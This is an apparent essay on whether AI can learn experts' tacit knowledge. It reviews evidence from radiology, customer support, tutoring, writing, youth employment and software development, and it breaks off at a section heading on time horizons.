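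These failures resemble the rare situations that delayed driverless cars. Developers often leave blurred, dark or ambiguous images out of the training set, so the models train on few of the cases that doctors also find hard.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Good results on a test set have misled people before. In 1998 American regulators approved early software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays), and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But researchers who looked at 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and did not detect more cancer.

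The evidence for current AI is much stronger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the main results of a Swedish trial. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening methods. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, AI assessed each mammogram first, sent it to either one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

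| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Cancers found between screenings matter because they include the ones the readers missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, since the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did achieve its main aim, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more.

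The detection figures probably overstate the benefit to patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while 82 and 93, respectively, were found later. Screening therefore caught 80.5% of the known cancers with AI (338/420) and 73.8% without (262/355). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

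The trial is still impressive as evidence about automation. The software replaced much of the work of a second trained reader, and the results were at least as good. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software did not replace the first reader. American clinics mostly use a single reader already, so most have no second reading to eliminate.

### Harder scans

Mammography suits AI well because it involves one type of image, one main question and a huge number of past examples. AI improved detection even in extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports detection rates of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it.

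General-purpose language models have done worse than radiologists on difficult cases from across radiology. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and several models on such cases. The radiologists got 83% right, the trainees 45% and OpenAI's GPT-5 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Google's model later got 57% right on the same cases.

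The research group then built a larger test of 200 cases, in which models also had to say how confident they were and could answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758.

A shortage of labelled examples may explain part of the gap. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested this on photographs of 200 skin growths with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Two of the strongest language models of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, correctly diagnosed 84 and 85 of them. A network with a 2015 design, which Lynch had trained for about twenty minutes on public skin images, correctly diagnosed 125. The test is small, and the public images may have resembled the test images. Even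 so, the result suggests that the language models lacked training on labelled images of this kind, which developers could provide.

Developers are also moving beyond models that look for one disease. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported, under a headline beginning "Hinton was wrong!", that the journal *Science* had published work on the first expert-level general-purpose imaging AI (*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*, 2026).

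Specialists can also be wrong when they overrule the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) examined scans for blood clots in the lungs. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been mistakes, although clots can also dissolve within a month.

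AI learned much of radiologists' tacit skill within ten years, but unevenly. It does best where labelled scans are plentiful, and radiologists still do better on unusual cases. AI's score on the first RadLE test rose from 30% to 57% in months, so the remaining gap seems unlikely to last for decades.

### The rest of the job

Radiologists also plan scans, discuss results with other doctors, teach, talk to patients and carry out procedures. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

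Suppose AI did all of that reading, and the rest of the work grew in step with the number of scans. Each radiologist could then handle 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as many scans, so the country would need 56% more scans to keep all its radiologists busy. An increase that large has happened before. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists got much faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

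The 36% figure is probably too low for the kind of radiologist Hinton had in mind. A reader of Works in Progress pointed out that the study's workday included meals and personal time, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists don't do. If a radiologist spends 60% of their time reading scans, the same calculation gives 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the number of scans would have to rise by 150%. Other duties give much less protection to a radiologist who does little besides read scans.

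Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that a list of tasks can explain what happened. In a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says he knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists keeps growing. The RadLE results are evidence against his claim about tasks, at least for general-purpose models. But Narayanan also says that few people could divide their own job into tasks such that automating each one would automate the whole job, which is a good reason to ask how the tasks are connected.

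### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job that has two tasks. AI can help a worker who still does both, or it can do one task alone and leave the other to the worker. The employer's choice depends on the cost of separating the tasks. If that cost is low, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over its task and the human job gets narrower. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them. The same three economists wrote a book on the idea, *Messy Jobs* (2026).

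In an invented example, each case needs two 30-minute tasks, A and B. A worker costs $1 a minute and AI costs $1 per case. If the AI assists the worker and cuts task A to 10 minutes, a case costs 10 + 30 + 1 = $41. If the AI does task A alone, a case costs 30 + 1 = $31, plus the hand-off, which is the cost of the worker's time catching up on what the AI did. Having the AI do task A alone is therefore cheaper than using it as an assistant only if the hand-off costs less than $10.

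| Cost per case | Weak bundle (hand-off $2) | Strong bundle (hand-off $25) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker without AI | $60 | $60 |
| Worker assisted by AI | $41 | $41 |
| AI does task A, worker does task B | $33 | $56 |
| Cheapest choice | Separate the tasks | Keep them together |

The worker's time per case falls from 60 minutes to 32 in the weak bundle and to 40 in the strong one. To keep everyone's hours the same, customers would have to buy 88% more cases in the weak bundle and 50% more in the strong one. In the model, workers in weak bundles therefore lose out once lower prices no longer lead customers to buy many more cases. A strong bundle doesn't guarantee employment either, but demand has to grow less to keep hours the same.

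Garicano lists three things that raise the cost of separation in his newsletter, Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*.

An employer may not know in advance which tasks a case will need, and so can't send each task to the right worker. For example, a routine chest scan may show something that calls for an urgent conversation with a surgeon.

Doing one task may also make someone better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the medical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.

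It may be impossible to measure how much each task contributed to a joint result. If AI drafts a report, a doctor signs it and the diagnosis is wrong, it is hard to say who is responsible.

Tacit knowledge matters most where doing one task helps with another, because the radiologist may not be able to say what the conversation with the patient changed. Unpredictable demand and joint results would keep tasks together in one job even if people could write down every skill the job requires.

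Driving has little of this protection. Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* that Garicano uses truck driving as his example of a "clean" job, one with a single task whose result is easy to check. Someone else loads the truck and plans the route.

Accounting contains both kinds of job. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall 6%. Garicano argues that the difference arises because clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which are easy to separate from other work, while accountants apply tax law to a particular client, sign audits and carry the legal risk. The contrast fits the model, but these are projections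 and don't measure what AI has done.

Online booking took over travel agents' searching and ticketing, and employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents mostly moved to planning expensive trips, and average pay at the agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. Part of that rise may only be due to the worst-paid agents leaving.

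### If separation becomes cheap

One reader of Silicon Continent objected that a bundle is strong only until AI makes separating the tasks cheap. A system that remembered the context of a case and handled surprises well would reduce the cost of separation. In the example, cutting the hand-off cost from $25 to $5 lowers the cost of separating the tasks to $36, which is below $41, so the strong bundle becomes weak.

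Garicano accepts much of this. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he argues that the real threat to workers is unbundling, and that if coordination gets cheaper, only "shells of jobs" will remain. Pay can then fall because everyone who used to do the whole job competes for what is left, along with less-trained people who could not have done the part AI took over.

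Better AI can also give employers a reason to keep tasks together. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a worker who does several tasks is paid for all the skills involved, for all of their working time. Take two tasks that each need one unit of skill and one hour. Two specialists cost 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, while one person who does both costs (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4, so the employer combines the tasks only if a hand-off between specialists would cost more than 2. If AI halves the time for each task, the costs fall to 1 and 2, and the employer combines the tasks if the hand-off would cost more than 1. But AI may also make the hand-off cheaper, so employers could end up either combining the tasks or splitting them.

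The experienced worker's protection may not extend to beginners. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while automation eliminates the junior role that used to do the automated task. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worries that AI is absorbing the routine work on which beginners learn. That would be a serious problem for a tacit skill, since a doctor who never learned to read scans could hardly tell when the software was wrong. The record number of training posts suggests that AI has not yet reduced the intake of radiologists.

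Garicano, Li and Wu's main answer to the objection is about authority and liability. Contracts and rules never cover everything, so somebody has to decide the remaining cases. That person needs the trust of people who would otherwise withhold what they know, and must be someone others can sue, dismiss or blame. Garicano grants that AI could in principle acquire this standing. But the courts, registries and professional licences that support human authority took centuries to develop, and AI has no equivalents.

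American radiology has rules of this kind. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses made by software alone. But the reader who raised the objection called such arrangements policy, which governments and companies can change. One exception already exists. IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, can work without a doctor reading the image. Its maker compensates clinics for harm from its errors if they used it as directed.

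Liability also does more to protect the radiologist's role than the number of radiologists. A rule that a doctor must sign every report doesn't limit how many reports one doctor can sign in a day. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but the total reading work fell by 44%. Pay could change too, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports that the physician Wendie Berg warns breast radiologists are exposed because their pay now depends mainly on how much work they bill.

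## Customer support and tutoring

A good support worker keeps asking questions when a novice would already have suggested a fix. A good tutor can tell whether a pupil who has just made a mistake needs a hint or a kind word first. Few of them could write down how they decide. But much of this work now happens in text chats, so support workers and tutors, unlike plumbers, leave a nearly complete record of what they did. A language model can learn from that record, as other neural networks learned from stored scans.

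Klarna's 700 support agents and Khan's tutor for every student were promises that AI would talk directly to customers and pupils. In the experiments below, AI mostly advised a person who did the talking. That is a smaller job, but it allows a fairly direct test of whether a machine can learn know-how that experts cannot explain. Researchers can give novices the machine's advice and see whether they start to perform like experts.

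### Advice learned from the best support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for an American company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes on average, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

A supplier further trained a language model from OpenAI's GPT family on the company's past chats. Labels on each chat recorded whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the worker was one of the company's top performers. Nobody had to explain what the top performers did differently. During a new chat, the tool showed the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

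The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people gave the three-hour training, the company had bought a limited number of licences, and managers avoided sending a whole team to training at once. As a result, colleagues in the same team started in different months. The researchers could therefore compare the change in each worker's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers who did not have it.

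Before the tool arrived, workers solved 1.97 problems an hour. The tool added 0.30, a gain of 15%. Managers chose which workers got the tool first, which could have distorted the comparison. But the estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 problems an hour, when the researchers used only differences in when whole teams started. A small randomised pilot, in which 22 workers got the tool, gave results close to the main ones.

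With the tool, the least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Workers with the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

This pattern is what we would expect if the tool spread the habits of the best workers, who already had them. The researchers also scored how similar workers' chats were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among those with the tool and stayed level among those without it. The 0.06 rise is larger than it looks, because even a high-skilled worker's own chats from before and after the tool scored only 0.67 against each other. The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive", since the mix of customers'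 problems also changes. Chats would also become more alike if the tool gave everyone the same sentences, even if nobody learned anything.

Outages of the tool are better evidence of learning. During outages, workers who had used the tool for three months still handled chats faster than before they had it, while those who had used it for one month were barely faster. The improvement appeared only among workers who had followed many of its suggestions from the start. These estimates are noisy because outages were rare.

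Some of the 15% gain came from whatever the tool had learned about judgment, but some had little to do with tacit skill. The tool saved the most time on moderately unusual problems, where a link to the right document helps a worker who has never seen the problem. It also improved workers' English.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger randomized experiment with the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. In early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 new support workers for four weeks. Those workers identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before. The assistant could improve the conversation, but Alibaba's rules still determined which solutions a worker could offer.

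At Alibaba, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest initial ratings and lowered them by 0.28 among the top fifth. The 0.81 estimate looks too high. Ratings for the low-rated workers with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, nearly the whole estimated effect, which implies that similar workers without it did not improve. But workers selected after a bad month usually do somewhat better the next month anyway. The size of the fall at the top is doubtful for the same reason. Ni and colleagues attribute that fall to the best workers switching more between simultaneous chats. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found small declines in quality at the top.

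Both studies found that AI helped weak workers much more than strong ones. That is good evidence that the software had learned something experienced workers know and beginners don't.

### What tutors do and what they say they do

Whatever the software company's model had learned about good support work stayed inside the model. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could put such know-how into words, as knowledge engineers in the 1980s had tried to get experts to do.

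They used 700 excerpts from real maths tutoring sessions with children in the first five years of American primary school. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake. In one, the tutor asks for 6 × 9 + 2 and the pupil answers 99. Each excerpt is paired with the novice tutor's actual reply and a reply that an expert teacher wrote later.

Researchers on an earlier project had interviewed four expert tutors and reduced their answers to three steps. Two of the steps were to choose a strategy and an intention, each from a list of ten. Cho and colleagues instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, with both replies, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' way of thinking. It produced eight steps, of which the second was to acknowledge the pupil's effort and the last was to offer encouragement.

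They then tested both sets of steps. First, GPT-4o used each set to reply to 122 new mistakes, then scored its own replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. Second, 456 people who had never tutored maths each wrote replies to five mistakes. They were divided into five groups, four of which got guidance. The researchers averaged each reply's scores for usefulness and caring, and measured how far that average fell below the one for the expert teacher's reply to the same mistake.

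| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the expert teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steps that experts stated in interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from 320 conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from 320 conversations, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

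The model scored 0.246 points higher with the steps inferred from conversations than with the steps experts had stated, and novices scored 0.517 points higher. Novices who used the inferred steps scored about the same as the expert teachers, though the margin of error was roughly 0.7 points either way.

The advantage was largely in tone. Novices scored 0.818 points higher on caring with the inferred steps than with the experts' steps. The overall score averages caring and usefulness, and it differed by 0.517, so the difference on usefulness must have been only about 0.2, which was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies from novices with the inferred steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

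The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of ten options. They didn't convey how often they used it or that it came first. In Harry Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but don't. It was never the kind of tacit knowledge most likely to delay automation. The result does confirm that asking experts is a poor way to find out what they do. GPT-4o wrote steps about as good as theirs without seeing any conversations.

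Another comparison weakens the claim that the model had uncovered hidden expertise. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tips from a college's web page on correcting students politely, its overall scores were about the same as with the eight steps. Replies based on the web page scored higher on caring, while those based on the eight steps scored 0.40 points higher on usefulness. So the model had learned something from the conversations about helping children with maths that the general tips did not contain.

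GPT-4o gave most of these scores. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation on usefulness was only 0.54. The main findings of the first test held up when models from other companies did the scoring or the whole task. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model whose steps improved nothing, so the method depends on a capable model.

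The task was also narrow. Each reply answered a single mistake in primary-school arithmetic, and no pupil read it. A tutor also has to notice whether a hint worked and try something else if it didn't. The experiment did not test this, or whether children would have learned more.

### Planning an article and writing it

Support workers already knew the product, and everyone who tutors primary-school arithmetic can do the arithmetic themselves. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people use AI for tasks further from their usual work. At IG, a British online trading company, 78 employees planned and then wrote an article for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts whose job included writing such articles, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly chose who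 could use the company's AI tool.

IG's executives graded the results from 1 to 5. These are the average grades reported in Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026):

| | Plan, without AI | Plan, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

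Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the last figure as 3.42, which Harvard Business Review reports as that group's grade without AI. Either way, AI barely changed the quality of their articles, although the participants took an average of 22 minutes to write with AI and 87 without it.

AI closed the gap in planning for both groups of outsiders. In writing, it brought the marketing specialists level with the web analysts but left the developers and data scientists about half a point behind. The researchers call this limit the "GenAI wall". In their view, a plan mostly follows a template, while an article requires many small judgments about tone and audience that come from experience.

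Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, and his co-author Candelon write in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (2026) that the developers and data scientists often made the AI's drafts worse. They cut phrases inviting the reader to sign up, and shortened the text because they preferred direct writing. If so, the wall was partly caused by people's editing, and IG might have got better articles by publishing the drafts unedited. In Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on office writing, people's edits did not raise the grades of ChatGPT's text either.

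But Harvard Business Review reports that many in this group pasted in the AI's text, and in those cases the AI's drafts must have been mediocre. There is no grade for the AI working alone to compare with. The groups were also small. The 12 web analysts were split between those with AI and those without, so each of their averages covers only a few people.

The experiment dates from 2024, and the AI tools of late 2026 are far stronger. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move. The marketing specialists did well because they could tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and that advantage seems likely to last longer. As long as a person has to approve the AI's work, somebody needs that judgment, and people have mostly acquired it by doing the work themselves.

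### How automating junior work could lose tacit skill

Olga Pirog, who used to run data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that a company which hires only experts to edit AI's output destroys its supply of future experts. System administrators describe something similar in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026). They say less experienced colleagues finish work quickly with AI but skip the hands-on practice and mentoring that used to come first. One administrator estimated that AI does "60 to 70%" of a task and that the remaining adjustments still take expertise. These are impressions, and nobody measured whether the younger administrators had become less skilled.

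In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) builds an economic model of this worry. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each expert who produces uses machines for some routine tasks and novices for the rest. A novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert in the next period.

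Novices therefore compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower wages. But wages cannot fall below zero, and banks do not lend against a skill that the borrower has yet to learn and the bank could never seize, so novices can offer only their labour in return for training.

If machines then learn to do more of the routine tasks, each top expert needs fewer novices. The rest work for less skilled experts, some of whom could not profitably hire anyone before. Output rises at first and every novice still has a job, but fewer novices learn from top experts.

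In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 novices work for top experts with a skill of 10, and the other 40 work for ordinary experts with a skill of 6.

- Before automation, the next generation's average skill is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4.
- If machines take over a third of the novices' tasks, the top experts keep only 40 novices, and the average falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6.
- If the machines also save the top experts so much supervision that each can run twice as many projects, they take on 80 novices, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

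The same technology can slow the spread of tacit skill or speed it up, depending on how much of the experts' time it saves. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits slowing better than speeding up.

The weakest assumption is that novices can learn a tacit skill only from a person. At the software company, workers who had followed the AI's suggestions kept some of their improvement when the tool crashed. Novices in Ide's model compete for access to experts, and a tool trained on the best workers' chats gives every beginner some of that access, at least where the work leaves a written record.

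Such a tool still needs experts to learn from. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the most skilled workers also followed more of its suggestions over time, even though their chats got slightly worse. The supplier used top workers' chats for further training, so if those workers mostly repeat the tool's suggestions, later versions will have fewer new solutions to learn. The researchers saw no sign of this during the study, which covered only the tool's early months. Support workers earned bonuses for their own results but, as far as the study shows, nothing for the examples they supplied.

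### Employment of workers aged 22 to 25

If employers are already automating junior work, young people should be finding fewer jobs in the occupations where AI is most useful. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) checked this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* using American employers' records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much language models could speed up or take over their tasks, and compared the top two groups with the other three.

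Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (1 − 0.89/1.10). In the data to July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the records contain no sign of mass displacement. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go, and base pay was hardly affected.

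Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind textbooks teach. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge first, and that recent graduates bring mostly this kind of knowledge to a job.

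This seems to clash with the support study, which Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote. In that study, an AI system appeared to pick up tacit skill and helped beginners most. The most likely explanation is a difference in the records the AI learned from. A general-purpose language model is trained on textbooks. To learn what a company's best support workers do, it needed that company's own chats, with labels showing which ones had gone well. Most experienced workers leave no such record. If that is what protects them, the protection will last only until somebody makes one, and AI developers already pay experts to produce examples of their work.

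The two findings also measure different things. A tool that makes beginners more productive may lead an employer to hire more of them, or to get by with fewer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on how many people the software company later hired.

### Other explanations for the gap

The payroll figures don't prove that AI caused the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say. The most obvious alternative explanation was rising interest rates, which hit hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work.

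The pandemic is harder to rule out as a cause. Some differences between occupations more and less exposed to AI began before ChatGPT, particularly around 2020, so part of the later decline could be a return to normal. But the exposed occupations were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and have fallen below it since.

Education is the most serious rival explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for how much schooling each occupation requires. This could mean that young graduates face a weak job market for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mean that AI has reduced the value of what graduates learned at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The payroll data alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

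The sample is another reason for doubt because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the country as a whole. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation.

Other studies disagree with one another. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Johnston and Makridis, who found, using data up to 2024, that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment some of the decline may have begun earlier. An effect within weeks of the release would be surprisingly fast, because few employers could have reorganised their work by then.

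AI probably accounts for part of the 19% decline in employment, though how much is unknown. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an assistant. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would not show that Ide's mechanism is at work, because the model depends on whom beginners learn from, which the payroll study does not measure. Ide can cite only anecdotal reports that some graduates now start at smaller, mid-tier firms. If they do learn less there, the shortage of skilled people will appear years from now, when today's experts retire, and employers will then have a stronger reason to automate the experts' work too.

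## Software development

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He expected that programmers would still decide what the software was for and how to design it.

Code suits machine learning unusually well. Programmers had already put billions of lines of it online, often with a record of every change and the discussion behind it. A computer can also check new code by running tests as often as the developer likes.

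The six months ran out in September 2025. That month Amodei said that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Soon afterwards he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which appeared about seven months after the forecast, concludes that it had not come true. But the answer depends on which code counts. (Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase.)

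| Code counted | Redwood's estimate of AI's share |
|---|---|
| Merged code, on some Anthropic teams | About 90% |
| Merged code, across Anthropic | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |

Redwood, an AI safety research group, compiled these figures from public remarks and private conversations, so they are rough. They cover only Anthropic, which is a charitable reading of Amodei's prediction. If he meant all professional programmers, his prediction was further off.

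AI can also write a high share of a team's code while raising its productivity only a little. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and AI then adds 9,000 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI's share is 90%, but the team finishes its main product no sooner. Redwood guessed that engineers at Anthropic would work less than twice as fast even if AI did write 90% of the code.

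By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. In June, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had already described AI-generated code in *Introducing FrontierCode* as becoming "the dominant path to production". They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, but their description seems fair. For code at the AI companies, Amodei's prediction probably came true months late rather than years late. He had expected programmers to still decide the purpose and design of the code, which both depend on knowledge that the code does not contain.

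### What a maintainer knows

A maintainer looks after a software project and decides which changes to accept. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote talk to software engineers, gives an example of what a maintainer has to know. An engineer named Binns looked after a program that measured wafers in a chip factory. The program collected some data that Binns meant only for its own use. When he changed what it collected, other teams complained because their software had come to rely on that data. Fixing a bug also made some teams' results wrong, because they had noticed the bug and compensated for it.

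Nobody could have learned this by reading Binns's program. Shaw also describes several papers from a 2026 conference in which researchers used AI to work out a system's design from its code. The AI was good at finding the parts and how they connect, but mostly failed to find the ideas behind the designers' arrangement.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured how much such knowledge speeds up work. It gave outside contractors five issues (reported bugs or requested features) from one of its own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. They were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, so most of the difference probably came from not knowing the codebase. Even a fivefold difference is large, but five issues from one organisation are too few to give a reliable ratio.

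METR also tested three AI models on the same issues. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted, so in that respect the models were like capable newcomers.

Most of what the contractors lacked was local knowledge, which somebody could have put into words. Binns's colleagues could have told him that they used his data, but neither side realized that he needed to know. Harry Collins calls such knowledge relational tacit knowledge, and companies have begun writing it down for machines.

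*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes what happened at Yahoo when AI agents lacked the company's knowledge. An agent would break an unwritten rule, an engineer would correct it, and the agent would then break another. Each correction used up some of the limited text the model can process at once. Yahoo's engineers therefore wrote 87 "skills", short packages that tell an agent what to do, which tools to use and what it must not do. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers said the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week.

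This is knowledge engineering again, as in the expert systems of the 1980s, but the language model can already program, so the engineers only have to write down what is particular to Yahoo. Written instructions do not always help, though. Bakal cites one study in which files of background instructions cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which such files made agents fail more often and cost over 20% more. The survey is also weak evidence, because programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

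### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 with sixteen experienced developers, who listed issues they needed to resolve in open-source projects they knew well. For each issue, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Quartz reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

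The trial is better evidence about maintainers using AI in early 2025 than about AI coding tools in general, though people still cite it as evidence that the tools don't work. The developers spent time explaining their code to the AI and checking and correcting its output because it lacked their knowledge of why the code was written that way. A newcomer to the same projects would have had less of an advantage over the AI. The sample was also small, at sixteen people, and agents that can work on their own for long stretches only became widely available in mid-2025.

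In February 2026, METR reported on its attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. It found some signs of a speed-up but did not trust them, mainly because of selection bias. By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted to use it.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5. But if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up to a trial, the measured time savings will be zero. METR's follow-up therefore probably underestimated the gain, by an unknown amount.

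One solution is to let everyone use AI and vary the model, as METR did in a November pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released about four months apart. But everyone worked on the same program, so the pilot cannot measure how well AI does against someone who has maintained a codebase for years.

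### Time horizons

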